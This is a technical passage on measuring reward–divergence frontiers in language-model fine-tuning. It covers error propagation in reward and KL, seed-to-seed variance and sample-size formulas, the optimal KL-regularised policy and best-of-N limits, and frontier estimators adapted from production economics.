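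The true divergence can be much lower than such a bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives hand-picked examples in which the divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. Using the formula in these cases places best-of-N too far to the right and makes it look worse than it is. More samples would not correct this error, because it comes from the formula.

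### Combining the two errors

The quantity of interest is usually the vertical gap between a model's point and a frontier. Errors on either axis change it. If the estimate of reward is too high, the gap looks too small. If the estimate of divergence is too high, the point moves to the right, where the frontier is higher, and the gap looks too large. With a frontier of slope s, in reward units per nat, the variance of the gap is:

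variance of the gap = σR² + s²σK² − 2sσRK

Here σR and σK are the standard errors of reward and KL, and σRK is their covariance, which equals their correlation times σR times σK. *Hyper-Fit* (Robotham and Obreschkow, 2015) gives this formula for fitting lines to astronomical data, with an extra term for real scatter around the line. It applies directly to a reward–divergence plot if the frontier is known and nearly straight over the width of the error.

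Suppose a model answers 100 prompts once each, with σR = 0.04 and σK = 0.4. The frontier's slope is 0.15, close to method B's between 5 and 10 nats in the invented table of three methods. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the gap is 0.0016 + 0.0036 − 0.0024 = 0.0028, so its standard deviation is 0.053. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard deviation of 0.072, and ignoring the error in KL would give 0.04.

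Sampling errors in reward and divergence are likely to be positively correlated when the evaluator computes both from the same responses. Training raised the probability of high-reward responses, so a sample with many of them tends to also have a high average log-ratio. If a model solves the training objective exactly, the log-ratio for each prompt increases linearly with reward, at a rate that matches the frontier's slope. Small sampling errors then move the point along the frontier and leave the gap unchanged.

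A more precise KL estimate therefore does not always give a more precise gap. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator removes some of the error in KL, but some of the removed error may have been cancelling error in reward. If the estimator lowered σK from 0.4 to 0.3 and the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, the standard deviation of the gap would be 0.054, no better than before.

Health economists face the same problem when they weigh a treatment's benefit against its cost, both estimated from the same patients. *Power and sample size calculation for incremental net benefit* recalculates the variance of the net benefit for several cancer trials, using the observed correlation between benefit and cost instead of assuming zero. This cut the variance by 36% in one trial but by only 2% to 7% in three others, so one has to measure the correlation rather than assume a typical value.

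To avoid estimating the covariance separately, an evaluator can subtract s times the estimated KL from the average reward for each prompt, then calculate the standard error of these differences across prompts. This standard error accounts for the correlation between reward and KL, and it remains correct when each prompt has several responses.

On a plot, two error bars show σR and σK but not the covariance. *Data analysis recipes* (2010), a guide to fitting models to data, recommends drawing each point's uncertainty as an ellipse, which tilts upward to the right if the errors are positively correlated and downward if they are negatively correlated. In the example above, a correlation of −0.5 would leave both error bars unchanged but raise the standard deviation of the gap from 0.053 to 0.087. If the errors are normal, an ellipse that extends one standard error from its center in each direction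 contains the true point about 39% of the time, and a 95% ellipse must be about 2.4 times as wide.

The ellipse can also be used to calculate the error in the gap at any slope. With the same σR, σK and correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.037 where the frontier is nearly flat (slope 0.02) and 0.144 where it is steep (slope 0.4). The same evaluation can therefore be precise enough to compare models at high divergence, where frontiers flatten, but too noisy to compare them close to the reference policy.

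## How much does a result change when training is repeated with a new seed?

Retraining with a new seed produces a model with a different true reward and divergence. Using more prompts makes the estimates of each model's values more precise, but it cannot reduce the variation between seeds.

### What the seed changes

The seed sets the order of the training examples, the responses sampled during training, and the starting values of any new weights. Many fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, that start partly random. In reinforcement learning, small early differences can grow because each update changes the responses the model samples next.

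Experiments differ in how much a new seed changes. *DAGent* (2026), which trains models to carry out research tasks, changes the data order and the initial adapter weights. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), which adjusts an image shown to the model, changes only the order of prompts and the sampled responses. DPO samples no responses during training, so if it trains all of a model's existing weights rather than a new adapter, data order may be almost the only source of variation.

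### Twenty DPO variants and a software fault

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each. All runs used one software framework, oxRL, so that the variants differed only in their loss function. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was scored by its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.12 points higher, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.013, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Because any of the 19 variants could have beaten DPO by luck, Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. ORPO's p-value was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO, a variant with no reference policy, differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5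 points lower.

This does not show that the other variants are equal to DPO. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the usual calculation gives about two standard deviations, even before the correction. Using DPO's standard deviation across seeds, that is about 4.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

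Li also discovered that many of the seeds had done nothing. The PyTorch component that shuffles the data uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes it another, and oxRL did not. In the main comparison of methods, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. This looked like perfect reproducibility but was really one run counted three times. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods:

| Method | Accuracy before the fix | First new run | Second new run | Third new run |
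|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66% | 53.90% | 55.19% | 53.98% |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.54% | 52.16% | 52.01% |
| KTO | 51.71% | 51.33% | 53.22% | 48.90% |
| DPO | 51.18% | 49.58% | 49.43% | 48.22% |
| SimPO | 43.44% | 36.85% | 38.06% | 41.09% |

The averages kept the original order, but DPO and SimPO each scored lower in all three new runs than they had originally. A single run of each method would often have put neighbouring methods in the wrong order. KTO's average is below IPO's and above DPO's, but KTO scores higher than IPO in three of the nine possible pairings of new runs and lower than DPO in two of nine.

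Li reports a standard deviation across seeds of 0.61 points for the new DPO runs. Li calculates this by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of seeds, n, rather than by n − 1, which makes the estimate too small when there are few seeds. The usual formula, with n − 1, gives 0.75 points. For DPO at three billion parameters, where two seeds scored 16.45% and 12.43%, the usual formula gives 2.8 points instead of the reported 2.0.

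The fault also makes the 20-variant experiment harder to interpret. Twelve of the variants had the same final loss for all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varied between seeds. Identical training followed by deterministic decoding should give identical scores, so it is unclear where that spread came from. This affects the main result, because ORPO's lead would easily pass the corrected test if DPO's deviation across seeds were 0.75 points instead of 2.3.

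Rankings also changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning ranked first of the five methods in the table and SimPO ranked last. At seven billion, SimPO ranked first with 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning ranked last with 76.4%. Only the largest models used LoRA, but Li found that LoRA made little difference at three billion parameters and concludes that size caused the reversal.

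Li did not repeat the seven-billion-parameter runs after fixing the fault, so each method has in effect one run at that size. The 9.4-point gap between first and last is probably too large to be seed noise, but SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could be. The reversal also depends on the scoring rule. Those figures count only answers in the requested format. When the scorer also accepts other formats, DPO leads with 85.0%, and SimPO drops to fourth of the five with 81.0%, less than a point above supervised fine-tuning.

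### When seed noise is larger than the effect, and when it is smaller

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. After spending weeks building new training datasets to raise accuracy, they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

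The paper describes training variation as roughly twice the ±3.4-point error from using 1,000 test items. This seems to compare the full range across runs with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

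The three scores look more like the result of an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. If one run in three fails this way, a set of three seeds will include no failures about 30% of the time, and the spread will then be misleadingly small.

Other properties of the same three models were stable. Their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words, and all three reasoned in Greek. Seed noise therefore has to be measured separately for each quantity.

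An effect can even change sign between seeds. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when an assistant should speak in a group conversation, and tested whether its decisions depended on the reasoning it wrote first. They counted how often the decision changed when they kept only the first half of the reasoning, and how often it changed when they substituted neutral filler. If the content of the reasoning matters, filler should change more decisions than truncation.

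With a reward for correct decisions, three seeds gave differences of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own test items. A second reward, which also rewarded the model for relying on its reasoning, gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The second reward's average advantage is 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054 across the six runs, so the data do not show that it improved on the first.

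Each significance test showed that one model's decisions depended on its reasoning in a certain direction. That is not enough to support a claim about the reward, which concerns all the models that training with it might produce. Mendi and Bent conclude that each training run, rather than each test item, counts as one piece of evidence.

The effect of a training change can be much larger than the variation between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs, and varied how strictly the reward tested those programs. A lenient reward used only small inputs, so correct but slow programs could pass. They repeated training at three levels of strictness, with three seeds each. Under a lenient reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's programs exceeded time or memory limits on 17.3% of attempts at hard problems,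 with a standard deviation across seeds of 1.3 points. Under the strictest reward, they did so on 8.7% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The difference is about nine times its standard error.

That intervention was large because it changed what the reward measured. Overall success was 61.7% and 61.6% under the same two rewards, a difference too small to detect even when results deviate by half a point or less across seeds.

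The size of the spread also depends on the method and the task. On four benchmarks, *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* reports seed deviations of 1.7 to 3.1 points for its own method and 0.9 to 1.6 for LoRA. On a fifth benchmark, the three scores for its own method ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while LoRA's stayed within 1.6 points of each other. *DAGent* reports deviations below 1.6 points on three benchmarks, and no single seed reversed its ranking of two training algorithms. Researchers comparing methods should therefore estimate seed noise for each one rather than use a figure from another paper.

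### Seed noise on the reward and KL axes

Nearly all of these studies measured accuracy or failure rates, so their results cannot serve as error bars on a reward–divergence plot. There is less evidence about reward. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators against the PickScore reward model. Across three seeds, its method scored 23.56 and a rival scored 23.22, with deviations across seeds of about 0.015 and 0.013. The gap is more than 20 times either deviation, but the comparison matched the methods on training time rather than divergence.

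Text models can vary much more. Chan and colleagues trained ten models per method on film reviews. Their confidence intervals imply standard deviations across seeds of 0.2 to 0.3 reward units for attention-based credit and 0.5 to 0.6 for ordinary RLHF. The two methods differed by 1.1 units.

There is even less evidence on how reward and KL vary together. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) scored models on fixed prompts throughout training with three seeds, and recorded their KL divergence and the spread of their reward scores. But it used these records to study how smoothly training went, not how much the finished models differed. The uneven curves in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* suggest substantial training noise, but there were too few repeats to measure it. The most direct evidence comes from Amini and colleagues, who trained five models with each KL estimator and found that both reward and KL varied widely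 with the standard one.

Comparing frontiers also requires the correlation between reward and divergence across seeds, because changing the seed can move a model along the frontier or away from it. For example, a run that happens to learn quickly may finish with more reward and more divergence. The formula given earlier for the variance of the vertical gap under evaluation noise also applies to variation across seeds.

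In an invented example, retraining with new seeds changes reward with a standard deviation of 0.15 and KL with a standard deviation of 1 nat, and reward along the frontier rises by 0.15 per nat. If reward and KL have a correlation of 0.8 across seeds, the gap between a run's reward and the frontier at the same KL has a standard deviation of 0.095, smaller than that of reward alone. If they are uncorrelated, the gap's standard deviation is 0.21. Whether a poor seed counts as noise or as inefficiency is a separate question.

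### How many seeds are enough?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies a standard formula for the number of seeds that each of two methods needs:

S = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

Here σ is the seed deviation and Δ is the true difference the experimenter wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84, and for 90% power it is 1.28. With a seed deviation of 5 points, the formula gives:

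| True difference | Seeds per method, 80% power | Seeds per method, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 22 |
| 3 points | 44 | 59 |
| 2 points | 99 | 132 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least ten seeds per configuration. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, ten seeds give 80% power only for differences of about 6 points or more.

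Verma warns that σ must come from separately trained runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run, or between prompts in one evaluation, does not measure variation between seeds. On a frontier plot, σ should be the standard deviation of the vertical gap across seeds. In the invented example above, this is 0.095, so detecting a difference of 0.1 reward units would take 15 seeds per method. Using the standard deviation of reward alone would raise that to 36.

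The formula also treats σ as known, which it rarely is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per configuration. They used an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points. Using the lower and upper ends of its confidence interval instead gives 3 seeds and about 400 seeds, respectively.

Confidence intervals also have to allow for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only a few seeds. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining, multiplies the standard error from three seeds by 4.30 instead of 1.96. The resulting 95% interval extends about 2.5 times the standard deviation across seeds on either side of the mean. It would extend about 1.2 times with five seeds and 0.7 times with ten.

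An experimenter can also try to reduce σ. Verma found that storing model weights in a 4-bit format instead of a 16-bit one cut the seed deviation by about two thirds. This reduced the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. But the two formats are different configurations, so a ranking established in one may not hold in the other.

### More seeds or more prompts?

A fixed budget has to cover both training and evaluation. If an experimenter trains S models and scores each on n fresh prompts, with one response per prompt, the variance of the average reward is:

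variance = σs²/S + σe²/(Sn)

Here σs is the standard deviation of true reward across seeds, and σe is the standard deviation of one model's scores across prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term, while more seeds shrink both. With σs = 0.08 and σe = 1:

| Seeds | Prompts per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.027 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.036 with infinitely many prompts. Doubling the number of seeds reduces the standard error by 29%.

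For two-stage samples like this one, the most efficient number of prompts per model is σe/σs times the square root of the cost of one training run divided by the cost of scoring one prompt. If σe/σs is 12.5 and a training run costs as much as scoring 10,000 prompts, that number is 12.5 × 100, or 1,250 prompts. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another seed.

σs has to be estimated from measured scores, which include evaluation noise. In this example, if each model were scored on 1,000 fresh prompts, the measured rewards would have a standard deviation of 0.086. Subtracting σe²/n from 0.086² and taking the square root gives the true seed deviation of 0.08.

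Most experimenters score every model on the same prompts. If those prompts are unusually hard, all the scores drop, and adding seeds does not correct this. Using the same prompts helps when comparing methods, however, because subtracting one method's average from the other's cancels the prompts' difficulty.

Suppose 60% of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts that affect every model equally. With five seeds per method and 1,000 prompts, the difference between two methods' scores has a standard error of 0.063 if each method is tested on a different set of prompts. Testing both on the same set, called pairing, reduces it to 0.052. Seed noise alone accounts for 0.051, so pairing removes nearly all the evaluation noise in this example. The gain would be smaller if some prompts suited one method better than the other.

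Training two methods with the same seed does not reliably shift their scores in the same direction. In Li's corrected runs, the third seed gave IPO, KTO and DPO their lowest scores but SimPO its highest.

Pairing on prompts can also make a comparison look far more certain than it is. With one run per method and the same 1,000 prompts, a paired test based only on differences between prompts would give a standard error of 0.028, but the true standard error, including seed noise, is 0.117. If two configurations were equally good on average, the test would still show a significant difference about 63% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

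## What is the best frontier that any method could reach?

The exact solution to the training objective gives the best frontier that any method could reach. This frontier depends only on the reference policy, the reward and the prompts, and researchers can estimate the solution's reward and divergence without training anything. Seeds and prompts determine how precisely an experimenter can measure one method's frontier.

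### The optimal policy

The optimal policy, π*, multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/λ):

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a reference policy gives poor, fair and good responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

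| λ | Poor | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 nats |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 nats |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 nats |

To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π:

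average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term λ log Z is the same for every policy. The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes this derivation in an appendix.

The same policy also earns the most reward available at its divergence. A policy with the same divergence and more reward would score higher on the objective, which is impossible. Each λ therefore gives one point on the highest possible frontier, and lowering λ traces the frontier outward from the reference policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy for each divergence budget is unique. The frontier's slope at each point equals λ, so the curve flattens as divergence grows.

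The horizontal axis usually shows divergence averaged over prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies a single λ to all prompts, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy on prompts where the reference policy's responses differ more in reward. Forcing the same divergence on every prompt would generally give a lower frontier.

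### When rewards follow a normal distribution

Suppose the reference policy's rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Multiplying this density by exp(r/λ) shifts it right by s²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. The gain (the increase in average reward over the reference policy) is therefore s²/λ.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². Here that is s²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives the frontier:

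gain = s √(2 KL)

Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. With s = 1, for example, a divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of 2, and 8 nats allows a gain of 4.

Mroueh proves a similar limit for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. No policy, however it is trained, can then gain more than σ√(2KL), where σ describes the tails. With heavier tails, the limit can include a further term proportional to KL, so it depends heavily on the reference policy's rare excellent responses.

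The parameter σ can be larger than the ordinary standard deviation. In the example with three kinds of response, the standard deviation is 0.67, and the normal formula gives a gain of 0.98 at 1.06 nats. The optimal policy gains 1.09, so an evaluator who used the normal formula as a ceiling would set it too low.

### An exact limit that needs no training

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the gain without assuming any distribution of rewards. The reward equals λ log(π*/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Averaging it over the optimal policy's responses, averaging it again over the reference policy's, and subtracting gives:

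gain = λ · [ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the normal case, both divergences are s²/(2λ²), so the formula gives s²/λ, as before.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves the earlier belief that gains scale with √KL, but the two results agree exactly when rewards are normally distributed. The new formula is more useful for other reward distributions.

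The Jeffreys formula still refers to the optimal policy, which nobody has. They therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance over the reference policy's own responses:

gain = Cov( r, exp(r/λ) / Z )

This works because the average over the optimal policy equals a weighted average over the reference policy, with weights exp(r/λ)/Z. For normal rewards, the covariance of r with exp(r/λ) is s²Z/λ, so the gain is again s²/λ.

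To estimate the limit, an evaluator samples n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and scores each one. For a chosen λ, response i receives the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

The two coordinates are then:

estimated gain = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ − (average of the rᵢ)

estimated KL = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ/λ − log( average of the exp(rᵢ/λ) )

For example, if four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and λ = 1, their weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.53. The weighted average reward is 1.46 and the ordinary average is 1, so the estimated gain is 0.46. The average of exp(r) is 3.46, whose logarithm is 1.24, so the estimated divergence is 1.46 − 1.24 = 0.22 nats.

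With unlimited samples from a normal distribution, the KL formula becomes (μ + s²/λ)/λ − (μ/λ + s²/(2λ²)), which simplifies to the correct value, s²/(2λ²). Repeating the calculation for many values of λ and averaging both coordinates over prompts gives the whole frontier from one set of scored responses.

### The limit has its own error

The estimate depends on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If the best kind of response appears once in a million samples, a set of 10,000 will probably contain none.

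The estimated divergence for a prompt also cannot exceed ln n, however small λ is. Rearranging the formula shows that the estimate equals ln n minus the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and entropy is never negative. The cap is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 nats for 10,000. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives bounds of this kind for several measures of divergence.

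The estimated gain is also capped, because no weighted average can exceed the best sampled reward. For normal rewards with s = 1 and λ = 0.2, the true point is a gain of 5 at 12.5 nats. The best of 10,000 samples averages only 3.85 above the mean reward, so the estimated curve ends at a gain of about 3.85 at 9.2 nats. The true frontier at 9.2 nats is 4.29, so the curve ends about 10% too low.

Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples, where D is KL(π* ‖ π₀), the divergence on the horizontal axis. Their result also covers estimates with normalised weights, like these. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the threshold for simulating rare events.

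The limit quickly becomes impractical to reach as the penalty shrinks. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the variance of the estimate to calculate that, with a reward standard deviation of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, estimating Z reliably would take about e¹⁰⁰ responses per prompt. The less demanding threshold from Chatterjee and Diaconis gives e⁵⁰ for normal rewards, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is still impractical.

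Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the effect of sample size. With 10 or 100 samples per prompt, the estimated frontier was too low and stopped too early. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlapped over most of the range, so the researchers concluded that about 1,000 are enough. That conclusion is reasonable at moderate divergence, but 1,000 samples cannot produce any part of the curve beyond 6.9 nats.

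### Where best-of-N should fall

The usual KL formula for best-of-N follows from ranking each response by u, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. For the best of N responses, u has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-N responses gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N.

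This derivation treats the responses as a continuum. A real model has discrete responses and may generate the same one twice, so the formula is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the example of a model with two equally likely responses. However large N is, best-of-N can at most choose the better response every time, so its divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

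The same paper proves that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long, varied responses, δ is tiny and the formula is nearly exact at moderate N. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the formula overstates the divergence even at N = 20.

The paper also proposes an estimator that uses the reference policy's probability for the chosen response. This estimator never exceeds the formula. In tens of thousands of random numerical tests, its average was never below the true divergence, although there is no proof that this always holds.

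Best-of-N is usually close to the limit but not on it. The table below is a calculation for normally distributed rewards with s = 1, where the formula is exact:

| N | KL divergence | Gain from best-of-N | Highest possible gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
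| 10,000 | 8.21 nats | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, assuming no two responses tie, best-of-N matches the optimal policy exactly if and only if the reward has a maximum and the chance of scoring below a given level falls exponentially as that level moves down from the maximum.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved that the two policies become close as responses grow longer, if tokens are independent and rewards add up across them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this result to tokens that depend on recent ones. In both proofs, N grows exponentially with response length and the gap shrinks only relative to that length, so the results are of little use for judging best-of-16 on a short summary.

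### How close do real methods come?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N, PPO and GRPO with the estimated limit on two tasks. For summarisation, they used Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts. For safety, they used the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr-7B on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They estimated the limit from 10,000 responses per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10, and placed best-of-N using the estimator described above. The table shows the largest gain anywhere in the range of divergence that the limit covered:

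| | TL;DR (up to 7.96 nats) | BeaverTails (up to 9.14 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-N | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| GRPO, highest run | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| PPO, highest run | 0.214 | 2.084 |

They report that best-of-N lay on or near the limit at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO were well below it throughout.

The near-equality of the top two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two gains agree at the right-hand end almost by construction. As λ approaches zero, the estimator puts all its weight on the highest-scoring of the 10,000 samples, which is the response that best-of-10,000 would choose. The BeaverTails curve ends at an average of 9.14 nats, just below the cap of 9.21, so nearly every prompt must have been close to its own cap there. Best-of-N also stays close to the limit at moderate divergence, which is more informative because 10,000 samples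 are plenty there.

It is more certain that PPO and GRPO fall short of the limit, because if the estimated limit is too low, they look closer to it than they are. Choosing the best run from each sweep also makes them look better. The sweeps had 15 runs per method on TL;DR and 13 on BeaverTails, and the main plot shows the runs with the highest gains among those with smooth learning curves. This rule excluded the two highest PPO runs on TL;DR, at 0.214 and 0.212, as too noisy, and the next best reached 0.187. Even the 0.214 run was 45% below the limit's maximum.

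The appendix labels no runs as repeats with new seeds, but five GRPO runs on TL;DR have identical listed settings. Their largest gains were 0.249, 0.251, 0.253, 0.256 and 0.277. If only the seed differed, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.011. The best GRPO run's shortfall of 0.105 is more than nine times that, so seed noise is unlikely to explain it.

Comparisons between trained models are less certain. Two GRPO runs on BeaverTails with identical listed settings differed by 0.195 (2.104 and 1.909), while GRPO's lead over PPO on the same task was only 0.033. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that both methods fell short of the limit on BeaverTails, but almost none about which method is better.

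Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the shortfall reflects a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods, but it could also come partly from the settings they tried. The limit also allows a separate ideal distribution for each prompt, whereas PPO and GRPO must produce one set of weights for all prompts. Best-of-N avoids this by scoring candidates separately for each prompt, but at N = 10,000 it must generate 10,000 responses to return one.

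### Inefficiency as a measured distance

A known ceiling makes it possible to score a single run without comparing it with other runs. The inefficiency score is the difference between the highest possible reward at the run's divergence and the reward it earned. Because the run and the optimal policy have the same divergence, the penalty terms in the objective cancel, leaving:

inefficiency = λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

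Here π* is the optimal policy at the run's divergence, and λ is the frontier's slope there. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for sequential decision problems, the underlying identity that a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals the penalty coefficient times its divergence from the optimal policy.

Suppose rewards are again normal with s = 1, and one run gains 1.8 at 2 nats while another gains 3.2 at 8 nats. The ceilings are 2 and 4, so the inefficiency scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Dividing these scores by the frontier's slopes at those divergences, 0.5 and 0.25, puts the runs 0.4 and 3.2 nats from their respective optimal policies. Ranking the runs by raw gain would put the run at 8 nats first, although it wasted more of its divergence.

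Estimating the ceiling involves no training, so the ceiling contains no seed noise. The run's reward and divergence contain evaluation noise and seed noise, so a measured point can land above the ceiling by chance. A point well above it suggests a mistake, such as an underestimated divergence or a ceiling estimated from too few samples. The ceiling applies only to the reward, reference policy, prompts and sampling settings used to estimate it. If that reward is a proxy, the ceiling limits only the proxy reward.

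When two methods have the same divergence, subtracting both rewards from the same ceiling does not change the difference between them, so the ceiling cannot make a noisy comparison more precise. It does show how much room for improvement remains, which comparing two equally poor methods with each other would not.

Its main practical limit is that the number of responses needed grows exponentially with divergence. At 20 nats, the e^D rule requires about 500 million responses per prompt. For models that have diverged that far, researchers have to draw a frontier from the runs they observed.

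## How do economists draw a frontier and score the distance to it?

Economists rarely know the most that a firm could produce from its inputs, so they estimate it from the firms that do best. Michael Farrell developed this approach in 1957, and Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, call it his most lasting achievement. Suppose two bakeries each use 100 kg of flour, and one makes 150 loaves while the other makes 120. If no bakery makes more than 150 loaves from that much flour, the second bakery is 30 loaves short of best practice, or 80% efficient. Researchers have since scored banks, hospitals and universities in the same way.

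### From firms to training runs

Alignment researchers do not usually describe their plots in these terms, but the parts correspond closely:

| Production economics | Alignment fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Firm | One training run |
| Input, such as flour | KL divergence from the reference policy |
| Output, such as loaves | Gain in reward over the reference policy |
| Production set: all feasible combinations of input and output | All combinations of divergence and gain that some policy can reach |
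| Inefficiency: output lost compared with best practice | Reward lost compared with the frontier at the same divergence |

Economists normally assume that a firm with no inputs produces nothing. The equivalent assumption for policies is provably true, because a policy with zero divergence from the reference policy is identical to it and so has zero reward gain. The frontier therefore starts at (0, 0), and finding that point requires no training.

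The analogy between firms and training runs is imperfect in two ways. A firm chooses its inputs, whereas an experimenter usually chooses a penalty and learns the divergence only after training. The statistical theory also assumes that firms are independent draws from one population. Separate runs can roughly satisfy this assumption, but checkpoints from one run cannot, and neither can runs selected for high reward.

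### Two envelopes around the same runs

Both standard estimators are envelopes, meaning they enclose every observed point. They differ in which unobserved points they treat as feasible.

**The free disposal hull (FDH)** rests on the assumption that waste is always possible. A bakery that can make 150 loaves from 100 kg of flour could also make fewer loaves, or use more flour to make the same number. The frontier at divergence x is then the best result anyone has achieved with that much divergence or less:

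FDH(x) = highest gain among runs with KL ≤ x

This gives a staircase that rises at each new best run. Its corners are the runs on the Pareto front, so many AI researchers already draw an FDH frontier without using the name. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes the Pareto frontier of error rate and cost as the typical way to evaluate language models on both measures. Free disposal is a safe assumption when the horizontal axis is the maximum allowed divergence, because a developer who accepts up to 6 nats can always use a model at 5.

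**Data envelopment analysis (DEA)** adds the assumption that any weighted average of feasible points is also feasible. If run i has gain gᵢ and divergence KLᵢ, the frontier is:

DEA(x) = highest Σ wᵢgᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢKLᵢ ≤ x, Σ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0

A computer can solve this as a linear program. With a single input and a single output, one can also draw the answer by hand as the lowest concave curve on or above all the points, continued horizontally after the highest one. *Operational Research* (2023), an overview of the field, explains that DEA follows a principle of minimum extrapolation, which means the estimated production set is the smallest one that contains the observations and satisfies the assumptions.

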